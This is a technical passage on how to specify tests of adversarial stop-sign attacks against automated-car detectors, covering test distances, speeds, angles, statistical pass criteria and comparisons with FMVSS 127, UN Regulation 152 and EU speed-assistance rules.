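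Tests with small model cars use real cameras and brakes, but some add the attack in software. In *RACF*'s stop-sign trials, software overlaid the patch on the camera image for 0.5 to 3 seconds, and only after the detector had found the sign reliably. This tests how well a car recovers when it suddenly stops detecting a sign, but a printed pattern would be there from the start. A car that remembers signs would also have had time to store the sign before the attack began.

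Production cars have the real camera, software and memory, but researchers usually see only the dashboard. When an attack fails, they cannot tell whether the detector recognised the sign throughout the approach or recognised it once and remembered it. Building on the memory experiment, a tester could park the car at each distance, show it the altered sign for one second, cover the sign and then drive past. If the car displays the sign afterwards, it must have recognised it from that distance. Comparing the results with those for a clean sign would show over how much of the approach the pattern hides the sign, without access to the car's software.

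## Choosing distances, angles and speeds for a test specification

Researchers have tested altered signs at distances from 0.2 m to 76 m, often without working out which of those distances matter to a moving car. A test specification should start from what the car has to do. For a car that stops at stop signs by itself, that means knowing how fast it approaches them, when it would normally detect one and when it must decide to brake.

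### Where the test should start and end

Test speeds should match those on the roads where the function operates. Wang and colleagues used 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) because 25 mph is a common limit at junctions with stop signs and 35 mph is the most common limit on US city streets. Tests would need lower speeds for a parking system and higher speeds for a system used on rural roads.

The far limit is the distance at which the detector first reliably finds a clean sign. An attack cannot hide a sign that the car would have missed anyway. "Reliably" needs a number, such as at least 90% of frames in a 5 m band. Applying that threshold to Wang and colleagues' road videos of a clean sign gives each detector a different far limit:

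| Distance | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 to 15 m | 71.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 20 m | 31.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 to 25 m | 0% | 80.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 25 to 30 m | 0% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 100% |
| 30 to 35 m | 0% | 6.7% | 52.3% | 100% |
| 35 to 40 m | 0% | 1.0% | 25.3% | 100% |
| 40 to 45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
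| Far limit | 10 m | 20 m | 25 m | 45 m or more |
| Highest speed for a gentle stop | 19 km/h | 30 km/h | 35 km/h | 49 km/h or more |

The last row assumes a 1-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², as before. With this camera, all three versions of YOLO would detect even a clean sign too late for a gentle stop from 50 km/h. A test at that speed could not measure the attack's effect, because the car would fail without it. The tester should report an ordinary perception failure and test the attack at a lower speed.

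The videos started too close to show the maximum distance at which Faster R-CNN can detect the clean sign, since it still detected the sign in every frame at 40 to 45 m. Wang and colleagues started at 45 m because they took that as the minimum braking distance for speeds above 50 mph (80 km/h). That figure assumes hard braking with no delay. With the delay and gentle braking, 45 m is enough to stop only from speeds up to 49 km/h.

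They also set the far limit differently when designing attacks, at the farthest distance at which the detector still finds a clean sign, even if only rarely. This suits an attacker, who wants to prevent every chance detection. A tester who used this limit would credit the attack with many misses that would have happened anyway.

The critical zone runs from the far limit to the braking decision distance, and a hiding attack has to work throughout it to prevent a normal stop. A car that first detects the sign between the braking decision distance and the minimum braking distance can still stop, but it has to brake hard. A tester can therefore also mark the minimum braking distance, which is where Wang and colleagues end their range.

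Recording should continue until the sign leaves the camera's view. For an appearing attack, even a false sign that the car first detects at 10 m could trigger sudden braking. The near limit depends on the lens:

near limit = focal length in pixels × sideways distance ÷ half the image width in pixels

For the camera assumed earlier, the centre of a sign 3 m to the side leaves the frame at 3.8 m, and one 6 m to the side leaves it at 7.5 m.

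The angles follow from the car's lane and the shape of the road. Moving one lane farther from the sign adds about 3.5 m to the sideways distance, which raises the viewing angle at 46 m from 4° to 8°. A bend adds more. The straight line from the car to the sign cuts across the bend, so it differs from the car's heading by half the angle through which the road turns between them:

extra angle in degrees = 28.6 × distance along the road ÷ radius of the bend

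A bend with a radius of 100 m adds 17° to the angle at 60 m and 3° at 10 m. On a straight road, steep angles occur only close to the sign, but on a bend they also occur in the critical zone. The specification should include bends in both directions, because a sign on the inside of the bend is at a larger angle from the car's heading, while the camera views the face of a sign on the outside at a steeper angle.

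### A stop sign on a 50 km/h road

Suppose the car has the camera, delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, and must stop level with a sign 0.75 m wide and 3 m to the side. In clean drives at 50 km/h, its detector finds the sign in at least 90% of frames from 60 m onwards. The test then divides into four zones:

| Zone | Distance | Pixels on target | Angle, straight road | Angle, 100 m bend | If the car first detects the sign here |
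|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-up | 70 to 60 m | 13 to 15 | 2° to 3° | 20° to 22° | It has detected the sign earlier than usual |
| Critical | 60 to 46 m | 15 to 20 | 3° to 4° | 17° to 20° | It can stop gently |
| Hard braking | 46 to 30 m | 20 to 30 | 4° to 6° | 14° to 17° | It can stop by braking at up to 6 m/s² |
| Too late | 30 to 4 m | 30 to 225 | 6° to 37° | 14° to 38° | It would need to brake harder still, and soon cannot stop in time |

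The bend angles are for a sign on the inside, measured from the car's heading.

A test that starts at 30 feet (9.1 m), like the one by Eykholt and colleagues, lies entirely within the last zone. At 50 km/h, the car would have passed its 46 m braking decision distance 2.7 seconds before filming began. The attack's success rate over those last 9 m could not show whether the car would have begun a normal stop in time.

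A real junction may move these boundaries. If the stop line is 3 m before the sign and the camera sits 2 m behind the front bumper, the camera is still 5 m from the sign when the bumper reaches the line. The car must then decide at 51 m, where the sign is 18 pixels wide, and the critical zone shrinks to 9 m.

Speed changes the length of the critical zone even more:

| Speed | Braking decision distance | Pixels on target | Critical zone | Frames in the zone |
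|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 m | 45 | 60 to 20 m | 144 |
| 40 km/h | 32 m | 28 | 60 to 32 m | 76 |
| 50 km/h | 46 m | 20 | 60 to 46 m | 30 |
| 60 km/h | 63 m | 14 | None | 0 |

Tests of a gentle stop are useful only up to about 58 km/h. At 60 km/h, the braking decision would have to come before the car could reliably detect even a clean sign.

For a given hiding pattern, the highest usable speed is normally the hardest test for the car, because the pattern has to work over a shorter distance. To prevent a gentle stop at 30 km/h, the pattern has to work from 60 m to 20 m, a stretch that includes the 14 m needed at 50 km/h. A tester with little time should therefore start with the highest speed. Tests of an appearing attack may need to start with the lowest speed instead, because a slower car records more frames in which the detector could report the false sign. But a false stop from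 a higher speed is more dangerous, so both ends of the speed range matter.

A full version of this example would cover 30, 40 and 50 km/h on a straight road, a left bend and a right bend. Driving past the altered sign 20 times and a clean one 20 times at each of these nine combinations would take 360 drives. If an attack failed in all 20 drives at one combination, its true success rate there would probably be below 14%.

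### Parked positions and continuous drives

A fixed grid of parked positions is easy to repeat. The tester can return to exactly 50 m, swap the sign and record again in almost the same light, and another laboratory can use the same positions. Nobody has to drive towards a sign that the car might ignore. But a grid can miss a narrow range of distances where an attack works. The infrared display, for example, succeeded at 10 m but almost never at 5 or 15 m. A grid also cannot show how long a run of missed frames lasts during a drive.

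Driving continuously toward the sign covers the distances between grid points and preserves the order of the frames. However, one drive is only one trial of the whole car, even if it contains 120 frames. The tester should reposition the sign between drives and vary the starting point slightly. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, frames are 46 cm apart, so moving the start by 20 cm changes the distances at which the camera records the sign.

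A sensible test uses continuous drives to find where the attack works, then takes repeated measurements from parked positions in and around the critical zone. Testers should judge the car by the drives, because only the drives involve its tracker, memory and brakes.

Testers also have to choose whether to sample at equal distances or at equal times. At constant speed, both methods give the same mix of frames, but a car that brakes spends longer near the sign. In the worked example, a car that passes the sign at a steady 50 km/h records 121 frames between 60 m and 4 m, with 25% in the critical zone and 11% in the last 6 m. If it stops gently instead, it records 150 frames, with 20% in the critical zone and 19% in the last 6 m.

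Averaging over time can distort the comparison with a clean control in a closed-loop test. The car slows down for the clean sign but may keep its speed when the attack works, so close frames get more weight in the clean run. Testers can avoid this by measuring the car's position and reporting a separate success rate for each 5 m band. They should also keep the frame times, because a tracker's output depends on the number of consecutive frames rather than the distance travelled.

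Averaging the bands can still mislead. Wang and colleagues' 71.2% success rate against YOLO v2 counts a 1 m band at the near end as much as each 5 m band, but the choice of range affects this result far more than the weighting does. Weighting every metre equally raises the rate only to 74%, while leaving out everything beyond 20 m, where the detector never found even the clean sign, lowers it to 34%.

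### Pixels as well as metres

Metres determine whether the car can stop, but they do not show how much of the sign the camera records. Wang and colleagues describe a 25 mm lens as common in driving systems such as Baidu Apollo. With the same 0.005 mm pixels as the camera assumed earlier, that lens has a focal length of 5,000 pixels instead of 1,200:

| | 6 mm lens | 25 mm lens |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign at 60 m | 15 pixels | 62 pixels |
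| Distance at which the sign is 15 pixels wide | 60 m | 250 m |
| Distance at which a sign 3 m to the side leaves view | 4 m | 16 m |

A test of an attack described as "effective at 60 m" would therefore be very different with each lens. The longer lens records more detail of both the sign and the attack pattern, but the sign leaves its field of view earlier as the car approaches. If a car has both kinds of camera, the tester needs a far limit and a near limit for each.

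Test reports should give the sign's width in pixels, both in the camera image and in the smaller image that the detector receives. A laboratory with a different camera could then calculate the distance at which the sign appears the same size. It still needs its own clean control, because cameras also differ in sharpness, noise and compression.

### An attack built for the range tested

A car may resist an attack because the attack was unsuitable for the test. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the pattern optimised for a wide range of sign sizes almost never hid the sign at 15 to 20 m, while the pattern optimised for a narrower range usually did. A tester who used only the wide-range pattern would have wrongly concluded that the detector was safe at that distance.

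The specification should require an attack optimised for the critical zone, using the sign sizes and angles in that zone. It should also fix how much of the sign the attacker may cover and how much the attacker knows about the car's software. If the critical zone changes with speed, one pattern optimised for the longest zone is not enough, because a pattern optimised for a shorter zone may be stronger there.

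The kind of pattern tested also affects the result. Eykholt and colleagues found that their attack failed at long distances or sharp angles, where the camera could clearly record only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. They suggested adding attachments to the edges of the sign to change its apparent shape. In the worked example, the sign is only 15 to 20 pixels wide in the critical zone, so a car could pass a test that uses small stickers and still be fooled by a sign with an altered outline.

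The tester should also check that the attack works under the conditions where it is reported to work. Wang and colleagues did this for their copy of Robust Physical Perturbations by repeating the original outdoor test. Their print hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%. Without such a check, the tester may conclude that a car is robust when the attack failed because of a bad print or a programming error.

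They had less success with the SIB attack on Faster R-CNN, which averaged only 5.2%. They suggested that their version of the detector differed from the one the attack was built for. But almost all of the attack's success came at 40 to 45 m, where it hid the sign in 47% of frames, while the detector found the clean sign in every frame. For a gentle stop from 50 km/h, the critical zone begins just beyond 45 m, where nobody filmed. The attack might have been much stronger there than its average, or it might have failed.

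The tester needs a clean control at every combination of speed, lane and bend. Alternating clean and altered drives helps separate the attack's effect from changes in sunlight. In a closed-loop test, the clean and altered signs cannot stand side by side, because the car would stop for the clean one. The tester must also clear the car's memory between drives, or a clean sign remembered from one run may protect the car in the next.

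### Distances, speeds and repetitions in existing rules

The most detailed rules for comparable tests are for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. UN Regulation 152 sets these rules for cars and light vans. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, reproduces the regulation's text in English. The EU's official Spanish version, available from Spain's state gazette (BOE), has the same speeds, offsets and repetitions.

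The US rule, FMVSS 127, appears in the online federal code, eCFR, as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. It will apply to most new light vehicles built from September 2029. These are the main tests for passenger cars:

| Test | Speed | Start of the measured approach | Sideways limit | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN 152, stationary car | 20, 40 or 42, and 60 km/h | At least 4 seconds before impact | 0.2 m | 2, plus 1 repeat if one fails |
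| UN 152, child crossing | 20, 40 or 42, and 60 km/h | At least 4 seconds before impact | 0.1 m | 2, plus 1 repeat if one fails |
| UN 152, bicycle crossing | 20, 38 or 40, and 60 km/h | At least 4 seconds before impact | 0.1 m | 2, plus 1 repeat if one fails |
| FMVSS 127, stopped car | Any from 10 to 80 km/h, or from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | 5 seconds before impact | 0.3 m | No number set |
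| FMVSS 127, pedestrian | Any from 10 km/h to between 50 and 65 km/h, depending on the scenario | 4 seconds before impact | 0.3 m | No number set |
| FMVSS 127, false braking | 80 km/h | 5 seconds before reaching the object | 0.3 m | No number set |

Where UN 152 gives two speeds, the lower one is for a fully loaded car. Both rules also include tests with a slower-moving car ahead, and FMVSS 127 includes tests with a braking car ahead and with pedestrians in the dark. In all these tests, the car approaches in a straight line.

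None of these tests uses a deliberately altered object or a road sign. UN 152 specifies an ordinary production car or standard soft targets, and its performance limits do not apply when the target's outline is unusual. FMVSS 127 also specifies standard targets. It bans stationary objects within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path unless the test calls for them, so a stop sign 3 m to the side would break its track rules.

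UN 152 leaves some room for harder tests. When conditions differ from those listed, the system must not switch off or unreasonably change how it responds. The manufacturer must demonstrate this, and the testing body may then run its own tests. An authority could perhaps use that provision to test with a car carrying an attack pattern, although the text does not mention one.

The false-braking test in FMVSS 127 is the closest match to an appearing attack. The car drives over a steel plate in one run and between two parked cars in another, and must not brake sharply in either. The test uses ordinary objects that might confuse a sensor, whereas an attacker would search for the pattern most likely to cause a mistake.

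The timing in these rules would need adjusting for a stop sign. At 50 km/h, starting 4 seconds away gives 56 m, which would miss nearly the first third of the critical zone in the worked example. Starting 5 seconds away gives 69 m, which covers the whole zone. FMVSS 127 lets the speed vary by 1.6 km/h either way, which moves the braking decision distance by about 2.5 m at 50 km/h. When the critical zone is only 14 m long, the tester should recalculate it from the measured speed of each drive. The 0.3 m sideways limit matters much less because it changes the angle at 46 m by only 0.4°.

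The rules are still changing. The Australian draft of UN 152 lets manufacturers simulate some tests if they carry out at least 30% physically, but the Spanish version doesn't include this option. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, the UN working group put forward another supplement to UN 152 for a vote in June 2026.

Two other documents could be relevant to altered objects. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets test procedures for intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit and often uses a camera to read signs. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2024), a draft protocol for 2026, covers collisions with cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its appendix on "robustness layers" would be a natural place to add altered objects.

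UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity, ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of a system working as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles. All three deal mainly with how manufacturers manage risk. A manufacturer could use attack tests as evidence under any of them, but would still have to justify the distances, angles and speeds it chose.

### A standard grid or a range for each vehicle

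The argument for a standard grid is that buyers and regulators could compare two cars directly if every laboratory used the same speeds, sign widths and angles. Researchers could also see whether a new attack improved on an old one. The emergency braking rules already allow this kind of comparison.

A fixed grid may include distances that do not matter for a particular car. A delivery vehicle limited to 30 km/h can wait until it is 20 m away to decide to stop, while a car at 80 km/h must decide at about 105 m. The relevant distance also depends on the task. A car that only displays the speed limit can read the sign at any point before it leaves view, but one that must slow gently from 80 to 50 km/h by the time it reaches the sign has to decide about 72 m away.

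A fixed grid also lets manufacturers tune a car to the test. FMVSS 127 reduces this problem by allowing tests at any speed within a range, so a manufacturer cannot prepare for only three values. An altered-object test could also have published limits, with testers choosing the exact speeds and starting points within them on the day.

When ranges are derived from each vehicle's use, a manufacturer could choose favourable assumptions. In the worked example, assuming braking at 6 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² shortens the braking decision distance from 46 m to 30 m. The critical zone then grows from 14 m to 30 m, giving the detector about 65 frames instead of 30 to find the sign. The same attack could then fail even though the car and its software had not changed.

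It makes sense to use both a small standard grid, set in pixels on target, to compare cars and drives through each vehicle's own critical zone to decide whether it passes. Regulators should fix the deceleration and the threshold for reliable clean detection, and the tester should measure the car's delay. Regulators should also require every car to detect a clean sign before its braking decision distance at the highest speed its maker allows. Otherwise, a car that detects clean signs too late would have no critical zone at that speed and could avoid the attack test.

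## What rate of attack success should count as failure

Suppose two attacks target the stop sign in the worked example, with the car approaching at a steady 50 km/h. One hides the sign from 60 m to 35 m, and the other hides it from 35 m to 10 m. Each works over half the distance and therefore in 54 of the 108 frames, so both have a frame success rate of 50%.

Under the first attack, the car detects the sign at 35 m. It travels 13.9 m during the 1-second delay, so it has 21 m left and must brake at about 4.6 m/s². That is harder than a normal stop but well within most cars' ability. Under the second attack, the car has detected the sign since 60 m and could have begun a normal stop at 46 m, before the attack started to work. A third attack, which hides the sign from 60 m to 25 m, leaves only 11 m for braking, and the car would need to brake at 8.7 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage.

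| | Hidden from 60 to 35 m | Hidden from 35 to 10 m | Hidden from 60 to 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average frame success rate | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Success at the worst position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Longest run of missed frames | 54 | 54 | 76 |
| Success in the critical zone (60 to 46 m) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Result | Stops by braking harder | Stops normally, if it remembers the sign | Probably overruns |

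The first two attacks score the same on each of the first three measures. They score differently on success in the critical zone, but the first and third attacks score the same on it. Only the result of the whole approach distinguishes all three.

### What each criterion catches and misses

In simulated drives by Wang and colleagues, changing how they sampled sign sizes raised one attack's average frame success rate only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but raised its violation rate at 25 mph from 0% to 90%. A test that failed the car only when the attack succeeded in at least 75% of frames would have passed it in both cases.

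An average over the critical range can mislead too. That same attack, with the new sampling, hid the sign in 54.7% of frames in the range. Another pattern, made for YOLO v5, hid it in 57.4% but caused no violations at 25 mph. It rarely worked at the short distances from which a car at that speed could still stop by braking hard.

The longest run of errors seems a better measure for a car with a tracker, but it can miss an attack that works by interrupting detections. With the Baidu Apollo settings that Wang and colleagues used, the tracker starts following a sign only after four detections in a row. If an attack hides the sign in every fourth frame, its frame success rate is 25% and its longest run of errors is one frame, yet the tracker never starts. For a hiding attack, testers should therefore also report the longest run of correct detections.

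| Criterion | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average frame success rate | Catches an attack that works almost everywhere, but ignores when the errors occur | Misses a short burst: half a second is only 14% of the 108 frames |
| Worst position | Catches a narrow weak spot, even one too close to the sign to matter | Catches a false sign seen from one place, even if too briefly to cause braking |
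| Longest run of errors | Catches a run that makes the tracker drop the sign, but misses regular interruptions | Catches a false sign that lasts long enough to track, but ignores how hard the car would brake |
| Success in the critical zone | Catches an attack that prevents a normal stop, but not whether hard braking would still work | Misses a false sign first detected close up, which may cause the hardest braking |
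| Any wrong behaviour per approach | Catches every failure to stop, but can miss a weak detector if a map or stored sign makes up for it | Catches every false stop, but misses false detections that happened not to trigger the brakes |

Wrong behaviour per approach is the best basis for passing or failing a car, because it is the only criterion in the table that measures what the car does. Testers need to define wrong behaviour in advance. For a hiding attack, the definition should at least include crossing the stop line, and a regulator could add braking harder than a set limit. For an appearing attack, it should include any stop or sharp braking that does not also occur in the clean control. The other measures can still help explain a failure or identify a car that passed narrowly.

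### What a vote does to the frame rate

Some of the confusion about frame rates comes from assuming that a car which votes over several frames will correct most errors. Suppose the car accepts a sign if the detector found it in most of the last 11 frames, and an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if the attack succeeds in six or more frames:

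P(wrong vote) = Σ<sub>k=6 to 11</sub> C(11, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>11−k</sup>

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 11. The formula gives:

| Frame success rate | Chance that the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 80% | 99% |

Taking a majority vote across frames makes an attack less likely to succeed if it works in fewer than half of the frames, and more likely to succeed if it works in more than half. Using more frames strengthens both effects. With 21 frames and a 60% success rate per frame, the vote is wrong about 83% of the time.

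The 30 frames in the critical zone contain two separate 11-frame windows, each decided by majority vote. A hiding attack that succeeds in 60% of frames has a 57% chance of winning both votes. An appearing attack with the same frame success rate may need to win only one, and it has a 94% chance of doing so. A single threshold for frame success therefore can't suit both kinds of attack.

These figures all assume that errors are independent between frames, but errors in neighbouring frames are not. When the vehicle is 46 m from the sign, the sign's image widens by only about 0.2 pixels from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses the sign once will probably miss it again. If the attack either succeeds in all 11 frames or fails in all 11, one that works 40% of the time defeats the vote 40% of the time instead of 25%.

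### Frames are not approaches

Frames from the same drive are not independent, so a long video is weaker evidence than its frame count suggests. When Chen and colleagues drove past their strong "person" sign, the detector recognised the stop sign in only one of 405 frames. If those frames were independent, the result would imply a true success rate above about 98%. But the camera moved only about 15 cm between frames, and all of them came from one day's footage of one print.

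Statisticians use a standard formula to estimate how many independent frames such a recording is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of frames in a drive, and r is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive. The 405 frames give about as much information as 10 independent frames if r is 0.1, and as two if r is 0.5. Estimating r requires comparing more than one drive.

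The 405 frames record one approach, so they count as one trial of whether a car stops. Chen and colleagues filmed three drives, each with a different pattern. Even if all three count as successes of one method, the result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. The drives therefore show that the attack can work over a whole approach, but not how often it would.

The success rates from their photographs are similarly uncertain. The detector reported the "person" sign as a person at 13 of 15 positions, a success rate of 87% with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%. The untargeted sign succeeded at 11 of 15 positions, with an interval of 45% to 92%, so the photographs cannot show which sign is more effective. These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the 15 positions as a random sample of views, but the researchers chose them.

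### How many approaches a test needs

If a car makes n independent approaches without a violation, the highest true violation rate still plausible at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This gives the 26% mentioned earlier for ten simulated runs, and roughly 3 ÷ n for large n. The next table shows how many approaches a tester needs to rule out rates above the one in the first column. A tester who tolerates one or two violations needs more approaches.

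| Rate to rule out | No violations allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test can allow a violation without becoming weaker. All three tests in the 5% row protect the public equally, but a good car is more likely to pass the longer ones. A car with a true violation rate of 1% would pass the 59-run test 55% of the time, the 93-run test 76% of the time and the 124-run test 87% of the time. A manufacturer confident in its car should therefore prefer a longer test.

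These numbers apply to one combination of speed, lane and road shape. The earlier example had nine combinations with 20 altered drives each. If the car completed all 180 drives without a violation, the average violation rate over the nine combinations would probably be below 1.7%, but the rate at any one of them could still be 14%, and an attacker would choose that one. Ruling out a 5% rate at every combination takes 59 altered drives at each, or 531 in total, plus the clean controls. A car with a 1% violation rate would have about one chance in 200 of completing all 531 without a violation.

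Track tests on that scale are expensive, so a practical specification might assign most of the drives to the combinations that look worst in parked tests. The tester must choose those combinations before the final drives and judge the car on new data. Otherwise, a combination may look worst only because of bad luck in the earlier test.

### Pass marks in existing rules

Vehicle regulators have already had to decide how many failed runs to accept, though for ordinary hazards and not for attacks.

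| Rule | Pass mark | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency braking, FMVSS 127 | No contact with the target | None |
| UN Regulation 152, 2021 text | Impact speed below a limit that depends on the test speed | One per scenario if a repeat succeeds, and at most 10% of runs in each category |
| EU speed assistance, sign test | Correct limit shown for every sign tested | None |
| EU speed assistance, road drive | Correct limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% on each road type | Not applicable |

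The US rule is the strictest. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, rejected carmakers' request that a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. The carmakers had pointed out that the US standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated attempts. NHTSA answered that the brake standard allows them because human test drivers need several tries to get the best out of the brakes, whereas in an emergency braking test the car or a robot applies them.

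The carmakers also listed sources of variation such as the track surface, headlamp aim and the design of the test dummy. NHTSA replied that these change little between runs at the same site, so extra runs would not average them out. Likewise, repeated drives past the same altered sign in the same light would not average out the effects of the print or the light, so the tester should vary both between drives.

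The arithmetic supports part of NHTSA's position. A car that fails one run in five would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 85% of the time, and only 21% of the time if it had to succeed in all seven runs. However, "no failures" means little unless the rule also sets the number of runs, which FMVSS 127 does not. The same car would pass a single-run test 80% of the time.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that no existing car could meet the standard reliably. In NHTSA's own 2023 research, the best car avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario with a car ahead, but not on every run of the hardest test. NHTSA cited rapid progress, with the share of cars that avoided a stationary car at 70 km/h in every run rising from 10% to 56% in one model year. In late November 2026, however, the agency proposed delaying compliance from September 2029 to September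 2031. Its administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

UN Regulation 152 is less strict in two ways. In the text that the Australian Government (2021) adopted, a passenger car without a heavy load must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 42 km/h, but when travelling at 60 km/h it may hit the stationary car at up to 35 km/h. The repeat run also means that a car that fails a fifth of its runs in a scenario would pass that scenario 90% of the time. However, with the standard speeds and loads, the 10% cap allows only about two failed runs in the tests with a car ahead and one in the pedestrian tests.

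The regulation also requires the manufacturer and the testing body to analyse the root cause of every failed run. If the test set-up was not at fault, the testing body may test other speeds. The same procedure would work well for altered signs. After a failed run, the tester could check whether the sign had slipped or the sun had been shining into the camera, then test nearby speeds to find the range over which the vehicle fails.

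The European Commission's speed assistance rule is the only one of the three that tests sign reading. The car must show the correct limit for at least three different signs, no later than 2 seconds after passing each one. At 50 km/h that is up to 28 m beyond the sign, so the rule doesn't test whether the car detects a sign in time to brake for it. The road drive covers 400 km and the pass mark is 90%, so a car can show the wrong limit for 40 km and still pass. That may be reasonable for a system that mainly warns the driver, but it would be far too loose for stop signs.

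Neither part of the EU test covers attacks. The signs must be uncovered and free of significant damage, including vandalism, that affects how they look. The manufacturer and the authorities also agree on the route in advance, and they aim to avoid the kind of extreme choice an attacker would look for.

### Zero, a margin or a level of risk

The simplest limit regulators could set for altered signs is zero, so that a car fails after any violation. This follows the US braking rule, and it suits a hazard that someone creates on purpose, since an attacker can reuse a single reproducible failure. However, the result depends on the number of test approaches. A car that passes after ten might have failed after 60, so a zero limit has to come with a minimum number of approaches. Cars also make ordinary mistakes, and under a zero limit all of them would be attributed to the attack.

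Measuring failure as a margin over the clean control accounts for the mistakes a car makes with unaltered signs, but detecting a difference takes many drives. With 20 drives past each kind of sign and no violations with the unaltered ones, a car would need five violations with the altered ones, a rate of 25%, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (four gives 5.3% in a one-sided test). If the rule fails a car only when the difference is statistically significant, a small test favours the manufacturer because it can easily miss a real increase. The rule should instead require enough drives to show that any increase is smaller than the margin. It should also set an absolute limit on violations with unaltered signs, or a car that often misses ordinary stop signs could pass because the attack made it little worse.

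The third approach ties the acceptable rate to likelihood and severity, as engineers often do for random faults:

expected harm = number of attacked approaches × share that end in wrong behaviour × average harm of each

This would let a regulator treat a car that stops late but safely more leniently than one that enters a junction at full speed. NHTSA used similar reasoning when carmakers asked it to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. It estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death each year, and it kept the ban on any contact.

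NHTSA could make that estimate because the US records nearly 55,000 frontal crashes with pedestrians a year. Nobody has comparable figures for attacks on signs, and past figures would be a poor guide because attackers respond to what works. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one set of conditions out of 100 and never in the others. If the conditions were picked at random, it would succeed 1% of the time. But an attacker who knows which conditions work can choose a junction and time of day that match them, and succeed every time.

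A sticker also stays on the sign, so it can affect every car that passes. If each car has an independent 1% chance of running the sign, the chance that at least one of 300 cars does so is 95%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a violation rate below about 0.017%. Demonstrating such a rate would take about 17,500 approaches without a violation, far more than anyone will drive on a track. Physical tests can rule out a serious weakness, but they cannot show that attacks succeed as rarely as regulators expect brakes to fail.

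The pattern used in the test matters as much as the number of drives. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a designer has a large advantage if the attacker must move first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the model, the designer can collect examples the method produces and train a new model on them. A car that passes a test with published stickers may therefore have learned to handle only those stickers. The tester should compute new patterns against the software under test and repeat the test after major updates.

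Gilmer and colleagues also offer a check on the result. An attacker with more freedom should do at least as well as one with less, because the freer attacker can copy anything the other does. If a poster covering the whole sign fools the car less often than two small stickers do, the tester probably hasn't found the best poster, so the car's pass against the poster is not reliable.

Of the three options, allowing no failures to stop over a fixed minimum number of approaches seems the best starting point, provided that the car also passes every clean control. Running 59 approaches at the most dangerous combination is feasible, and if the car stops every time, the true failure rate for that attack at that combination is unlikely to be above 5%. If the car fails to stop once, the tester could extend the series to 93 approaches, but only under a plan fixed beforehand that accounts for the second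 chance. Less severe errors, such as late braking or a brief false slowdown, could instead be allowed a margin over the clean control.

### Missing signs and misread signs

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the stop sign attack may be the wrong thing to test. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, all without a computed pattern. Knocking it over hides it from every model, at every distance and angle and in any light, and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

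Wind also blows signs down, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so designers already have to build cars that cope safely with a missed stop sign. A hiding attack adds little danger if a car can do this, and a more robust detector will not solve the problem if it can't. Gilmer and colleagues add that a detector that resists small alterations but does worse on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

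This is a strong argument against treating the detector's frame success rate as a measure of danger. It also suggests adding a control that sign tests usually omit, in which the car makes a series of approaches with the sign covered or removed. If the car stops safely in those, perhaps because its map includes the junction, it should also stop when a sticker only hides the sign. If it drives through in both cases, the car depends on a single sign, and the manufacturer should fix that first.

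But a misread sign may affect the car differently from an absent one. With no sign in view, the car can fall back on its map or slow down because the junction looks unfamiliar. If the car misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, the false reading may override the map or make the car speed up. A misreading can also be safer than a miss. In Chen and colleagues' drive past the "person" sign, the detector reported a person in nearly half of the frames, and a car might slow down for a person at the roadside. A test with a covered sign would not reveal either effect.

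The objection applies less well to appearing attacks, because removing a sign cannot make a car stop on an open road. But these attacks also have an everyday comparison, such as the shirts with road signs printed on them that Gilmer and colleagues note are sold in shops.

How long an attack lasts also matters. Drivers can see a fallen sign, and someone may report it within hours. Stickers that pass for graffiti could stay up for weeks. Even with a low success rate per approach, they could cause more violations in total than a fallen sign that affects every car for an afternoon. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, although they found no convincing case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could see.
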